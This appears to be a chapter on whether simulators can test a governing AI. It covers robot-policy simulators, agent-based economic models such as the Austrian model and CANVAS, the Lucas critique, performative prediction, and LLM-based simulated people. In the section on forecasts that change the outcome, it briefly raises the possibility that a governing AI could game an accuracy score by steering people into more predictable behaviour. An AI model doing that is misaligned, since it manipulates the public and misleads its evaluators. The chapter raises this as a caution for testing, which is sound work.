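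The real success rates are uncertain too. With 25 attempts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. In the marker task, π0 succeeded in 48% of real trials and π0.5 in 60%, but 25 attempts each are too few to tell reliably which is better. So the real ranking the researchers use to judge the simulator may contain mistakes.

Averages over more tasks and policies are more informative. Ranawaka and colleagues found a mean r of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks. Jain and colleagues paired six real environments with simulated copies and ran each policy 20 times in each real environment. The average r was 0.9, and the lowest in any environment was 0.81. To get these correlations, they first had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so the policies they tested in simulation were slightly altered versions of the released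 ones. Without this training the correlation was too low to rank the policies, and with too much of it the correlation fell again.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report an even closer match in *RoboWorld*. Their simulator is a video model with no physics equations. It was trained on recordings of real robots, and it generates each new camera image from the preceding images and the robot's latest action. They took the opening images of trials in RoboArena, a large real-world ranking of robot policies, and let eight policies act in the generated video for 30 seconds at a time. A language model then scored the 4,186 videos. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real-world scores, and the whole evaluation took about 100 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

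That figure describes averages over many tasks, so it doesn't establish that the simulator is right about any particular task. The correlation was also lower when Jeon and colleagues used fewer trials. Objects in the generated videos sometimes disappear, so the researchers instructed the scoring model to give credit for progress before such an error. If money vanished from a simulated bank, an economist would find it harder to judge how the AI would otherwise have done.

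### When the simulator meets a new policy

A correlation between simulated and real results for one set of policies may not hold for the next policy. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a set of online reading notes on robot simulators, describes a test by the developers of AutoEval, a system that automates trials on real robots. They tried a policy called Open-π0 on a task at a sink, both on a real robot and in a kind of simulator that had earlier ranked other policies correctly on all but one task with the same type of arm. Open-π0 failed all 50 simulated attempts but succeeded in 47 of 50 real ones. A developer who trusted the simulator would have rejected a policy that nearly always worked. The notes conclude that a simulator's fidelity depends on the family of policies being tested, so evidence of fidelity for one family doesn't establish it for another.

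Failing to prepare the policies can have a similar effect. Ranawaka and colleagues ran five policies in a PolaRiS simulation without the extra training that its developers recommend. On a task of putting a cup in a bowl, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was −0.396. The policy with the lowest real success rate, 68%, had the highest simulated one, 76%, so a tester choosing by simulated score would have picked the worst of the five. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, and PolaRiS would probably have done better with the recommended training. The result still means that a simulator's published accuracy applies only to policies prepared in the same way.

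A simulated test can also be so easy that good and bad policies get similar scores. On Libero, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies that Jain and colleagues tested scored between 90% and 95%, though their real performance ranged from poor to good. How closely simulated rankings match real ones also depends on the simulator. *Sim-as-eval* describes a comparison of three simulators against the same real trials, in which the rank correlations were 0.700, 0.575 and 0.400.

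Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates for anyone certifying a policy. Ranawaka and colleagues trained their two-armed robot purely in simulation to throw away trash. It succeeded in 97% of simulated trials and in none of the real ones. When they added variant objects to the training, real success rose to 45% with three variants and was 28% with nine, while simulated success stayed at 97% or 98%. A developer who saw only the simulated score would have missed the improvement. The same system also underestimated π0's success at dish stacking by 66 points, so a tester couldn't correct its scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

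This is a serious problem for testing a governing AI. Suppose economists showed that a simulated country correctly ranks thirty past governments by performance. Human politicians ran all thirty and chose from a fairly narrow range of measures. An AI that resets taxes every month, in combinations no finance ministry has tried, is a new kind of policy. The economists could not infer from the simulation's success with human governments whether its score for the AI was about right, far too low or far too high.

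### What robots have and societies lack

The good results in robotics depend on conditions that are so ordinary in a laboratory that they are easy to overlook.

Robot tasks are short, so researchers can discover a mistake in the simulator on the same day. A 30-second simulated trial in RoboWorld can be checked against a real trial that also takes 30 seconds. If a cut to the school budget in year three lowers wages in year eighteen, researchers would have to wait fifteen years to check whether a simulated country had predicted the effect correctly. Economists could check the simulated country's forecasts one year at a time, but no single year's check would reveal an effect that takes fifteen years to appear. The number of steps is not the main difference. The 30-second trial has about 450 images, compared with 240 steps for twenty years of monthly decisions, and Wang and colleagues report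 stable simulated video for more than ten minutes, or over 9,000 images.

Robotics laboratories can also repeat a test from the same starting conditions. Ranawaka and colleagues used the same 25 starting positions for each object with every policy they compared on a task. Starting partway through in the simulator, with the drawer already open, raised the mean correlation on three harder tasks from 0.902 to 0.951. A real country can't be reset, and other countries differ too much from it to serve as a second trial.

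Validation also takes many real trials. SimFoundry used 29 pairings of a policy with a task, across seven tasks. At 25 attempts per pairing, that makes 725 trials. The same number of twenty-year trials with governing AIs would take 14,500 years of government. Many of the robot trials failed, which was necessary because researchers can't tell whether a simulator identifies bad policies unless they also try bad policies in reality. A failure in a laboratory means a dropped cup, but to validate a simulated country in the same way, people would have to let AIs that they expected to govern badly take charge of real countries.

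Comparing simulation with reality is also easier in robotics because everybody can agree on whether the cup is in the bowl. There is no undisputed measure of how well a country is doing, as Rittel and Webber argued, so there is no single real result to compare with the simulated one.

Stable physics is the condition that societies lack most. Robots wear out and motors heat up, but a table's friction doesn't change because somebody publishes a forecast about it. People do react to forecasts, so publishing a simulation's results could make the simulator less accurate. Roboticists can validate a simulator this month and rely on much the same physics next month, whereas economists would have to keep revalidating theirs.

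Some parts of government come closer to meeting these conditions. An AI that selects tax returns for inspection handles thousands of similar cases, and inspectors learn fairly soon whether a selected return was wrong. Testers could validate a simulator of that work roughly as roboticists do, with paired trials and a count of ranking mistakes. But the task is limited, and a good result would be weak evidence of how the same AI would set tax rates.

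## Building a model economy and checking it against data

Economists have only one real history to test a simulated economy against. They set the model to the state of the economy at some past date, let it run, and compare the result with what happened next. Until recently, most builders of agent-based models showed only that their models produced familiar patterns, such as booms and busts, or a few huge firms among many small ones. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, call this a weak test, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can produce almost any pattern. Their model forecasts actual figures for the Austrian economy, and later teams, including one at the Bank of Canada, have built on it.

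### One agent for every Austrian

The model contains one agent for each person and each firm in Austria. At the end of 2010 that meant 4.7 million people in the labour force, 4.1 million outside it, and about 611,000 firms in 62 industries. The model also includes a government, a banking sector, a central bank, and foreign buyers and sellers.

Each kind of agent follows simple rules. Workers earn their industry's wage, unemployed people receive a benefit, investors draw dividends from the firm they own, and people outside the labour force receive social benefits. They all spend a fixed share of their expected disposable income on consumption, 94% in the 2010 version. Firms use inputs in fixed proportions, so a bakery short of flour bakes less bread and can't make up the difference with extra labour. A firm goes bankrupt when it owes more than it owns. The central bank follows a Taylor rule,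 a formula that raises the interest rate when inflation or growth is high.

Nobody in the model understands how the economy works. To guess next quarter's output, every person and firm uses the same formula,

expected output = α × last quarter's output + β,

with output in logarithms. They re-estimate α and β each quarter from the record so far, and do the same for inflation. Economists call this an AR(1) rule, short for an autoregression (a regression of a series on its own past) that looks one step back.

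Most of the model's numbers come from public tables published by Eurostat, the European statistical office. The number of people outside the labour force comes from the census. The mix of inputs that each industry uses comes from input–output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. Poledna and colleagues calculated the income tax rate, 21.3%, by dividing the income tax that households paid by the income they paid it on. They estimated parameters from past trends only for a few things that the model doesn't explain, such as exports and government purchases.

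This responds to an old complaint about agent-based models, that a modeller can adjust free parameters until the output looks right. Few free parameters remain here, but the modellers still chose the rules, and another team could write different ones using the same tables.

### A simulated quarter

Each quarter runs in the same order:

1. *Expectations.* People and firms forecast output and inflation with their AR(1) rules. Firms use the forecasts to plan production and set prices.
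2. *Shocks.* The program draws random disturbances to those expectations and to exports, imports, government purchases and the economy of the euro area.
3. *Loans and jobs.* Firms seek credit, and those with vacancies pick from the applicants in random order.
4. *Production and sales.* Firms produce what their staff, machines and materials allow. Buyers then visit firms in random order, and are more likely to visit large or cheap ones. If the firms they visit have sold out, they keep part of their money.
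5. *Accounts.* The program updates everyone's savings and debts, and the next quarter begins.

A model economy can fall into a slump that no one programmed. If foreign orders fall, exporters are left with unsold goods and cut production. They lay off workers, who spend less, so other firms lose sales, and some go bankrupt without repaying their loans. The bank then has less capital and lends less.

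To make a forecast, Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times, simulating twelve quarters each time, and averaged the results. The average shows the economy's expected path but not how often a run ended badly, which would matter more to someone certifying a governing AI as safe.

### The forecasting record

Poledna and colleagues started the model from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and compared its errors with those of standard methods. The main statistical benchmark was a *vector autoregression* (VAR), which predicts each series from the latest values of all of them. A *vector error correction model* (VECM) adds long-run relations between the series. They also used an AR(1) and a *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model, the type that central banks use most, in which households and firms plan optimally and usually know how the economy works.

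Three years ahead, the agent-based model's typical error for GDP was about 3%, compared with 5.8% for the VAR, but the difference is not statistically significant. Ten years of data contain only three separate three-year periods, so even a large gap could be luck. The VECM had smaller GDP errors than the agent-based model at every horizon, and the plain AR(1) was about as accurate as the agent-based model throughout. The last result is unsurprising because the simulated firms plan their output with an AR(1) rule.

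Results for other variables were mixed. The agent-based model again predicted inflation about as well as the AR(1). For household consumption, the DSGE model did better than the AR(1) at every horizon, but none of the gains was significant. For interest rates, the DSGE model's errors were roughly two and a half to three times those of the AR(1), while the agent-based model roughly matched the AR(1).

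The claims for the model have also become more modest. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, the 2020 working paper by Poledna, Miess and Hommes, said the model could "significantly outperform" the standard models in the long run. The published version says only that it can compete with them, which fits the results better.

Two features of the exercise make all the models look better than they are. The researchers used final, revised statistics, whereas a forecaster at the time would have had early estimates and input–output tables four or five years old. The test period also begins after the financial crisis of 2008 and ends before the pandemic, so it excludes the two shocks a government would most have wanted to foresee.

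### A central bank's version

The Bank of Canada relied mainly on two large models, ToTEM and LENS. It explained in *CANVAS* (2022) that realistic behaviour and detailed differences between households and between firms are hard to build into such models. Its researchers therefore adapted the Austrian model, using 19 industries and one agent for every hundred Canadians. In the journal version of *CANVAS* (2024), Hommes, He and colleagues describe the Canadian model as one of the first agent-based models that a central bank has used for projections of the whole economy.

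Canadian firms in the model have a more detailed rule for setting prices. Suppose a bakery offered 100 loaves last quarter and customers wanted 110. If it charges less than its competitors, it raises its price by 10%. If it charges as much or more, it bakes 10% more bread. A bakery with unsold loaves cuts its price if it charges more than its competitors, and bakes less if it charges less. Every firm also allows for expected inflation and changes in its own costs.

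The table compares forecasts from both countries. Each figure is the percentage by which a model's typical error was smaller (+) or larger (−) than a VAR's, and an asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Forecast | Model | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, GDP | Agent-based | −13.0 | +25.6 | +46.0 | +49.2 |
| Austria, GDP | VECM | +11.9 | +56.6* | +67.1 | +64.6 |
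| Austria, inflation | Agent-based | +9.8 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Canada, GDP | CANVAS | −0.1 | +14.8* | +18.4* | +33.6* |
| Canada, GDP | ToTEM | −27.2 | −73.4* | −58.5* | −33.8 |
| Canada, inflation | CANVAS | +10.2 | −4.5 | −9.7 | −1.8 |
| Canada, inflation | ToTEM | +14.4 | +1.9 | +8.0 | +6.4 |
| Canada, consumption | CANVAS | −49.1* | −20.5 | +11.7 | +34.5 |
| Canada, consumption | ToTEM | −49.2* | −76.7* | −56.6 | −39.2 |

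CANVAS forecast GDP well. At horizons of one year or more, its errors were significantly smaller than the VAR's, and they were also smaller than those of an AR(1), which the Austrian model had only matched. It was weaker on inflation, which the Bank of Canada has a mandate to control, and ToTEM forecast inflation better at every horizon. CANVAS's errors for exports three years ahead were 38.5% larger than the VAR's.

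Hommes and colleagues also used CANVAS to explain how the economy behaved during the pandemic. They entered the actual fall in each industry's output in early 2020. In a further scenario, they also entered actual imports and exports up to the end of 2021. Simulated inflation followed the real figures most closely in that scenario, and they concluded that inflation was caused by the rush of demand after the lockdowns and by more expensive commodities from abroad. The researchers had to supply the shocks themselves, as Mi and colleagues did when they imposed a pandemic by hand, so the exercise is evidence only about how a shock spreads.

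The model also has no mortgages, though loans secured on homes make up more than 80% of Canadian household debt. Hommes and colleagues expect the model to understate how much shocks reduce household spending because of this omission. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, a 2024 extension of the Austrian model, adds housing markets.

### What a good forecast shows about an untried measure

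The plain AR(1), which contains no taxes, households or firms, forecast Austrian GDP as well as the agent-based model did. Accurate GDP forecasts are therefore not evidence that the agent-based model gets the effects of taxes right.

The rules show better which measures the models can assess. Poledna and colleagues apply one average income tax rate to everybody, although the real Austrian tax is progressive. An AI therefore couldn't use their model to compare a flat tax with a steeply progressive one without adding new rules. In CANVAS, everyone in the labour force either works or looks for work, and the number of people outside it is constant. A 90% income tax would cut people's spending, but nobody would give up their job in response. In the tax experiment by Mi and colleagues, by contrast, lower taxes raised output mainly through longer working hours.

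Schools are a harder case because better teaching doesn't make workers more productive in CANVAS, and Hommes and colleagues leave changes in technology to later research. If an AI cut the school budget in year three, the model would show teachers losing income and nearby shops losing sales, but no loss of skills in year eighteen.

Good forecasts indicate that a model's accounts add up, its starting point is right, and its rules don't produce absurd results within three years. That may be enough for estimating next year's receipts after a small change in VAT. But forecast accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between models for studying policy measures. Hommes and colleagues note that simple statistical models often forecast as well as DSGE models or better, yet have too little structure to be useful for decisions on monetary policy.

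A more direct test would use a past tax reform. Economists could calibrate the model on data from before the reform, impose the new tax rates and compare the predicted effect with the real one. To measure the real effect, they would have to estimate what would have happened without the reform, using another model or a group of people to whom the reform did not apply.

### One history, several causes

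*Calibration* means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits observed data. Furtado (2023), in *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool*, warns against validating a model with the data used to calibrate it, since the parameters were chosen to fit that data. He also stresses that a model that reproduces a pattern is only a candidate explanation, because other models, perhaps ones nobody has thought of, could reproduce it too.

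Suppose, for example, that in every recession on record, exports fell by 5%, the government ran short of revenue and raised taxes by 1% of GDP, and GDP fell by 2%. In model A, the tax rise accounts for 1.5 points of the fall in GDP and the lost exports for 0.5. In model B it is the other way round. Both models fit every recession exactly. But if an AI now raises taxes by 1% of GDP while exports are steady, model A predicts that GDP will fall by 1.5% and model B by 0.5%.

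More recessions of the same kind would not help to choose between the two. The economist needs years in which taxes and exports moved separately, and governments seldom raise taxes at random. Scientists call this inability to tell models apart from the data *equifinality*, and it is not limited to toy examples. When Mi and colleagues put the same path of government borrowing through two respectable models, output rose in one and fell in the other.

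The Austrian model avoids part of the problem because most of its parameters come from accounts rather than from fitting the history of GDP. But accounts don't record the reasons for people's behavior. The tables show that households spent 94% of their income, but not whether families were short of money, confident about the future or simply used to spending that much.

Evidence about individual behaviour can narrow the choice. Furtado recommends checking the agents' behaviour against surveys as well as the totals, and the price rule in CANVAS is broadly in line with what Canadian firms tell interviewers about their costs and prices. The program itself also needs checking. Furtado describes *artefacts*, in which a modeller credits one assumption with a result that another produced. He also reports that often only a handful of people can run a model properly, and that outsiders are unlikely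 to have tested it before it reaches officials. An AI that tries thousands of unusual measures would be more likely than a minister to run into such faults.

### Artificial societies with known rules

Nobody can look up the true causes of events in a real economy to check an economist's explanation. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, avoided this problem in a programme called Ground Truth. Four teams each built an artificial society and kept its rules secret, and two other teams studied those societies as social scientists would. The work took 30 months and involved hundreds of people. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme from inside one of the two research teams.

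All four societies were agent-based models. In one, people moved around a city's streets, made friends, earned money and caught diseases. In another, groups competed for income and took part in elections. The third simulated families facing a hurricane, and the fourth simulated a country with an insurgency and food shortages.

The research teams had three tasks in each society. The *explain* task was to map which features caused which. The *predict* task was to forecast behaviour, sometimes after a hypothetical change. The *prescribe* task was to choose measures that would bring about some result, such as more friendships or fewer deaths. The builders then carried out those measures in the simulation and recorded what happened. The *prescribe* task is close to the job of a governing AI, except that the builders could run the simulated society forward as often as they liked.

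The teams learned a good deal about the hidden rules but recovered only part of them. Graziul and colleagues report that having several sub-teams study the same society with competing methods revealed many aspects of its structure that single methods had missed. Most methods helped little with most tasks when used alone, so the team tried many, including deep neural networks, to reach plausible solutions. At one point they also posed problems to an online community of programmers.

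The researchers' existing knowledge sometimes misled them. Variable names suggested real-world causes that the builders hadn't included, and the researchers assumed that some features must be present because they couldn't imagine human life without them. In the first two phases they had to request data, much as a scientist would commission a survey. In the third, the builders gave them all the data, hundreds of gigabytes, and the difficulty was finding what mattered.

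Graziul and colleagues also found that imperfect knowledge of the causes could be enough for robust predictions. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants forecasts, but it is a mixed result for anyone testing a governing AI, because a team can predict a society well while misunderstanding some of its causes, and those mistakes may matter only once the AI does something new. The artificial societies were also easier cases than a real one, because each had a fixed set of rules that somebody had written down.

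### When people respond to the rule

Even a correct causal model can go out of date when the government changes its behaviour. In 1976 Robert Lucas raised this objection to the large models of his day, and economists call it the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose every tax cut on record was a one-year rebate, and everyone knew it was temporary. A family that receives €1,000 and spreads it over twenty years spends an extra €50 a year, ignoring interest. An economist who compares past tax cuts with past spending concludes that each euro of tax cut raises yearly spending by 5 cents. An AI then permanently cuts the family's tax by €1,000 a year. The family can count on the money every year and may spend all of it. If it does, the €50 of extra spending predicted from the economist's estimate is a twentieth of the true figure.

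The data and the arithmetic were correct, but the figure of 5 cents described families living under governments that gave only rebates, and more data from those governments would not have changed it. The critique applies especially to a governing AI because people can learn its policy. If firms notice that it grants a tax credit whenever investment is low, they will delay buying machines until the credit comes, so the rule itself will cause low investment.

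DSGE models address the objection by assuming that people know how the economy works and adjust immediately when the rules change. Agent-based modellers find that implausible and reply that their own agents learn. In CANVAS, households and firms re-estimate their forecasting rules every quarter, and the central bank re-estimates its own. Hommes and colleagues cite work suggesting that agents with simple learning methods may be consistent with the Lucas critique "to a certain extent".

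We can test that reply with the tax example. Households in the Austrian model spend 94% of expected disposable income whatever the source, so they would spend about €940 of a €1,000 tax cut. That is about right for a permanent cut, but far too high for a one-year rebate if real families would spread the money over twenty years. The agents learn about total output and inflation, but the share of income they spend doesn't depend on how long a tax cut will last.

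Firms in CANVAS also learn slowly. Suppose they start with 92 quarters of data, about what a record from 1997 to 2019 would give, and growth has averaged 0.5% a quarter. A new policy then lowers the true average to 0.3%. After two years, only eight of their 100 quarters come from the new conditions, so the average they calculate is 0.484%, which reflects 8% of the change. The latest quarter's growth also affects their forecasts, but unlike real firms, they do not respond to news. If the AI announced a tax rise for next January, people in the real country might shop in December to avoid it, while the simulated ones would not react until the tax had changed the figures.

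So learning agents answer the critique for slow drifts in growth and inflation, but mostly not for responses to a particular policy measure. Some researchers go further and let simulated workers relearn their whole behaviour under each new tax, as in the AI Economist experiment, where an AI also learned to set the taxes. Others use language models as agents, which can at least read a policy announcement. Both approaches still need evidence that the simulated responses resemble human ones.

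### Forecasts that change the outcome

People respond to forecasts as well as to measures. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They treat the data as depending on the predictive model in use, so a new model is applied to a slightly different world from the one that produced its training data. In one of their examples, a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

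Suppose an economy grows by 1% plus half of whatever growth the government has publicly forecast. If the forecast has always been 1%, growth has been 1.5%. When the statisticians correct their forecast to 1.5%, growth rises to 1.75%, and after several more corrections both forecast and growth approach 2%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, meaning that the forecast is correct once its own effect is included. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the new data leads to a stable point if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. When reactions are strong, as in a bank run, each correction can make the next error larger.

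A stable forecast may not be the most accurate one available, because another forecast might steer people into behaviour that is easier to predict. This is a reason to be cautious about scoring a governing AI on the accuracy of its predictions, since it could raise its score by making people's lives more predictable.

The Austrian model contains a form of the same effect. When α in the firms' forecasting rule is exactly 1, everyone expects growth of β and raises output by β, so the economy grows at that rate as long as firms have enough workers, machines and credit. Poledna and colleagues find that α is usually close to 1, so the economy tends to follow whatever growth path people already expect. However, the simulated Austrians form their expectations only from past figures and random shocks. To simulate the AI publishing a gloomy forecast, an economist would have to guess its effect on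 expectations and enter the guess by hand.

A check against past data can't reveal errors that arise when people react to the AI's forecasts, because the people in the record had never seen those forecasts. A simulator could predict the last twenty years perfectly and still start to go wrong as soon as officials publish its results.

### Letting AI build the models

A careful tester would want several rival models of the same economy and would have to revise them as people's behaviour changed. That takes a lot of skilled work, some of which AI systems might do. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for measuring how well they can do it. It has 20 full scenarios, which run from setting a goal to analysing the outcome and come with expert solutions. It also has 65 narrower tasks, such as calibrating agents' behaviour, and 200 program-generated tasks.

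They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, two language models from 2024, with up to 40 minutes for each task. GPT-4o with web search did best, with a "coverage rate" of 24.5% on the full scenarios. This rate is a BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases an answer shares with the expert's, not the share of scenarios the system handled. It would heavily penalize a sound analysis in different words, but barely penalize an answer for writing "rise" where the expert wrote "fall".

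The share of required steps that a system completed is more informative. The best result was 23.7% on the full scenarios, 17.4% on the narrower tasks and 10.5% on the generated ones. Some of the other measures are hard to trust. For example, Kang and colleagues define one as the error in the agents' behaviour but treat a higher value as better.

Much stronger language models have replaced both of those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. A new round would also need to score answers against something better than an expert's wording. One option is Ground Truth's method, in which an AI models an artificial society and recommends a policy, and the testers then run the society's true rules to see whether the policy works.

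## Filling the model with simulated people

The agents in the Austrian and Canadian models can't respond to news, so some researchers replace the agents' hand-written rules with *simulated people*, language models prompted or trained to answer or act as a given human would. Each month, the program might prompt a simulated person with its wages, its savings and the latest news, ask how much it will spend, and pass the answer to the rest of the model economy. The modeller then has to show that real households would answer the same way.

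Researchers already use simulated people to study government measures. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. It also lists earlier simulations of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy and of a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. Many researchers and companies call a simulated person a "digital twin", although it usually lacks the live data link that the National Academies require a digital twin to have.

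### How a language model stands in for a person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher tells the model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old woman from Ohio with two children and conservative views, and then asks the question. The answer draws on what the model's training text implies about such people, so two women with the same profile tend to get the same opinions.

A richer prompt describes one real person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and views on society, and followed up on their answers. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt that told the model to imitate the person interviewed. Other versions of the prompt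 used the person's survey answers, either alone or with the interview.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by continuing its training on records of what people chose or answered. Centaur's developers, for example, fine-tuned a model on a large collection of psychology experiments written out as text, and claimed that it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim has drawn pointed criticism. Fine-tuning needs examples of the behaviour in question, but nobody has records of how people behave under a governing AI.

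For a simulation that runs over time, builders give each agent a memory. The program stores what the agent has seen and said, finds the entries relevant to the current situation, and adds them to the prompt. In *Lyfe Agents* (2023), for instance, an agent summarises its 15 most relevant memories before an interview. Many systems also prompt the agent to write a plan and then act on it. Agents interact when one agent's words or actions are added to another's prompt.

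The best-known example is *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a small town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. After two simulated days, the researchers asked each inhabitant whether they had heard about a Valentine's Day party and who was running for mayor, to see whether news had spread. The share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. But the inhabitants were fictional, so there was no real town in which to check whether people get to know each other that fast.

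### What the 85% is a percentage of

Park and colleagues could compare their simulated people with real ones. In their first version, from 2024, they reported that the simulated people reached 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, this figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the simulation got right. Dividing makes sense because people change their minds, misread questions and pick between two options almost at random, so no simulation could match every answer.

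Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The first column of the table gives their new results, and the second gives each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Who or what answers | Same answer as the person | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
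| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that always gives the most common answer, whoever it is simulating, scores 75% on the scale that produced the 85%. The demographic prompt scores barely higher. Interviews and surveys raise the score much more, and together they close two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency.

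The two-hour interviews helped predict people's politics, but a model economy depends more on what people do with money, and the simulation predicted that poorly. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation built from interviews and surveys missed their choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, so the interviews apparently added nothing useful here. The participants themselves differed from their earlier choices by 0.21.

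### Predicting the results of experiments

Someone testing a governing AI cares more about how people would respond to a change than about what they think now. Survey experiments measure this on a small scale. Researchers show one random group of people a message, give another group a different message or none, and compare the answers. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each group, and took the difference between the groups as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which equalled or beat the forecasts of human judges. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model can't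 have remembered all the results. The work has since appeared in *Nature*, and Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, calls the predictions surprisingly good.

Field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary lives, are closer to what governments do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature and reported an accuracy of 78%. The system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which governments often deal with.

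These are the best results in the field, but simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be much too large or too small. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and the simulations. Simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, but the simulation from interviews and surveys typically made the effects 4.9 times too large. With demographics alone, the factor was 8.2. If the same pattern held for a tax office choosing between two reminder letters, simulated taxpayers might well identify the better letter, but the office would budget for about five times the extra revenue it would get. The experiments also measure what people say or do soon after reading something, so they are a poor guide to how families adjust to a tax over ten years.

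### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether simulated people resemble the specific humans they are modeled on. They built digital twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances and reasoning, and put all those answers into the prompt. They then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies and gave them and their twins identical questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.20.

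The twins' accuracy looked better, but at 74.8% it was only slightly above the 73.4% that the same model scored with no information about the person. Even random answers scored 62.9%. Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to its human's, so on a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 83%.

The correlation is much lower than in the 2024 version of the interview study partly because the two teams calculated it differently. In that version, Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with the simulation's across all the questions. Suppose nearly everyone likes free school meals and nearly everyone dislikes a tax on bread. A simulation that gives everybody those two answers will match most people well, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people,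 one question at a time, so their figure measures how well the twins reproduce which people are more in favour than others. A tester would need that kind of accuracy to find out which families a policy drives into debt.

The researchers then found five patterns in the errors, including the following three. First, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the model's generic answer than to the person's. Second, the twins' answers were stereotyped, since twins with all 500 answers behaved much like twins with only demographic details. Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, while a government's benefits go mostly to people outside that group.

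The fourth distortion is a slant in the twins' opinions. Compared with the people they were modelled on, the twins were more trusting of others, more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare, more favourable to some kinds of regulation, and more accepting of algorithms that decide whom to hire. A simulated public with these views might accept high taxes and government by an AI more readily than a real public would, and the test would then overrate the AI.

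The last is hyper-rationality. Twins knew facts that their humans didn't know and reasoned more strategically. They also behaved differently in familiar and unfamiliar experiments. Many people stick with whichever option is preselected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the classic experiment in training. A governing AI would often put people in situations that nobody has written about, where twins have no published result to imitate.

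Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results. Trying GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur made little difference, and the best correlation in any version was 0.23. Park and colleagues, who adopted many of the same measures in their rewritten paper, are more hopeful. In their data, adding interviews and surveys to the prompt roughly halved seven of eight distortions and made the simulated people agree with the humans they represented more often than with the model's generic answer. The eighth distortion, hyper-rationality in the economic games, did not improve. Park and colleagues asked about attitudes that an interview about someone's life is likely to touch on, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' questions concerned situations new to the participants. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. If so, reactions to unfamiliar policies from a governing AI would be among the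 harder ones to simulate.

### Will larger models close the gap?

These results may change as language models improve. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that improvement helps, using 85 models that shared the Qwen3 architecture and a source of training text. The models differed in size and in how much computation went into training them, over a hundredfold range. Each model predicted how groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, what people chose in psychology experiments, and how individual Americans answered a survey in 2019, based on their answers in earlier rounds going back to 1986.

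Errors fell steadily with more computation on all three tasks. Ziems and colleagues added 35 larger public models and extrapolated the trend. They estimate that raising accuracy from 72% to 90% in one experiment on learning from rewards would take about 40 times as much computation, which is feasible.

The forecasting task is the closest of the three to simulating a country over time, and it improved most slowly. The best model predicted 65% of the 2019 answers. Another five percentage points would take more than a thousand times the computation, and on present trends accuracy would level off at about 77%. Larger models were hardly better at simulating some human traits, including aversion to risk, which affects how much people save and whether they start a business. Ziems and colleagues chose five experiments where size had helped least and fine-tuned models of different sizes on human data.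 Larger models still did no better on four of them.

Gains were also uneven between countries. A model's general ability explained 60% of the differences in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis. The link between ability and accuracy tended to be weakest for regions that the training text mentions less. The same problem could affect groups within a country that write little online.

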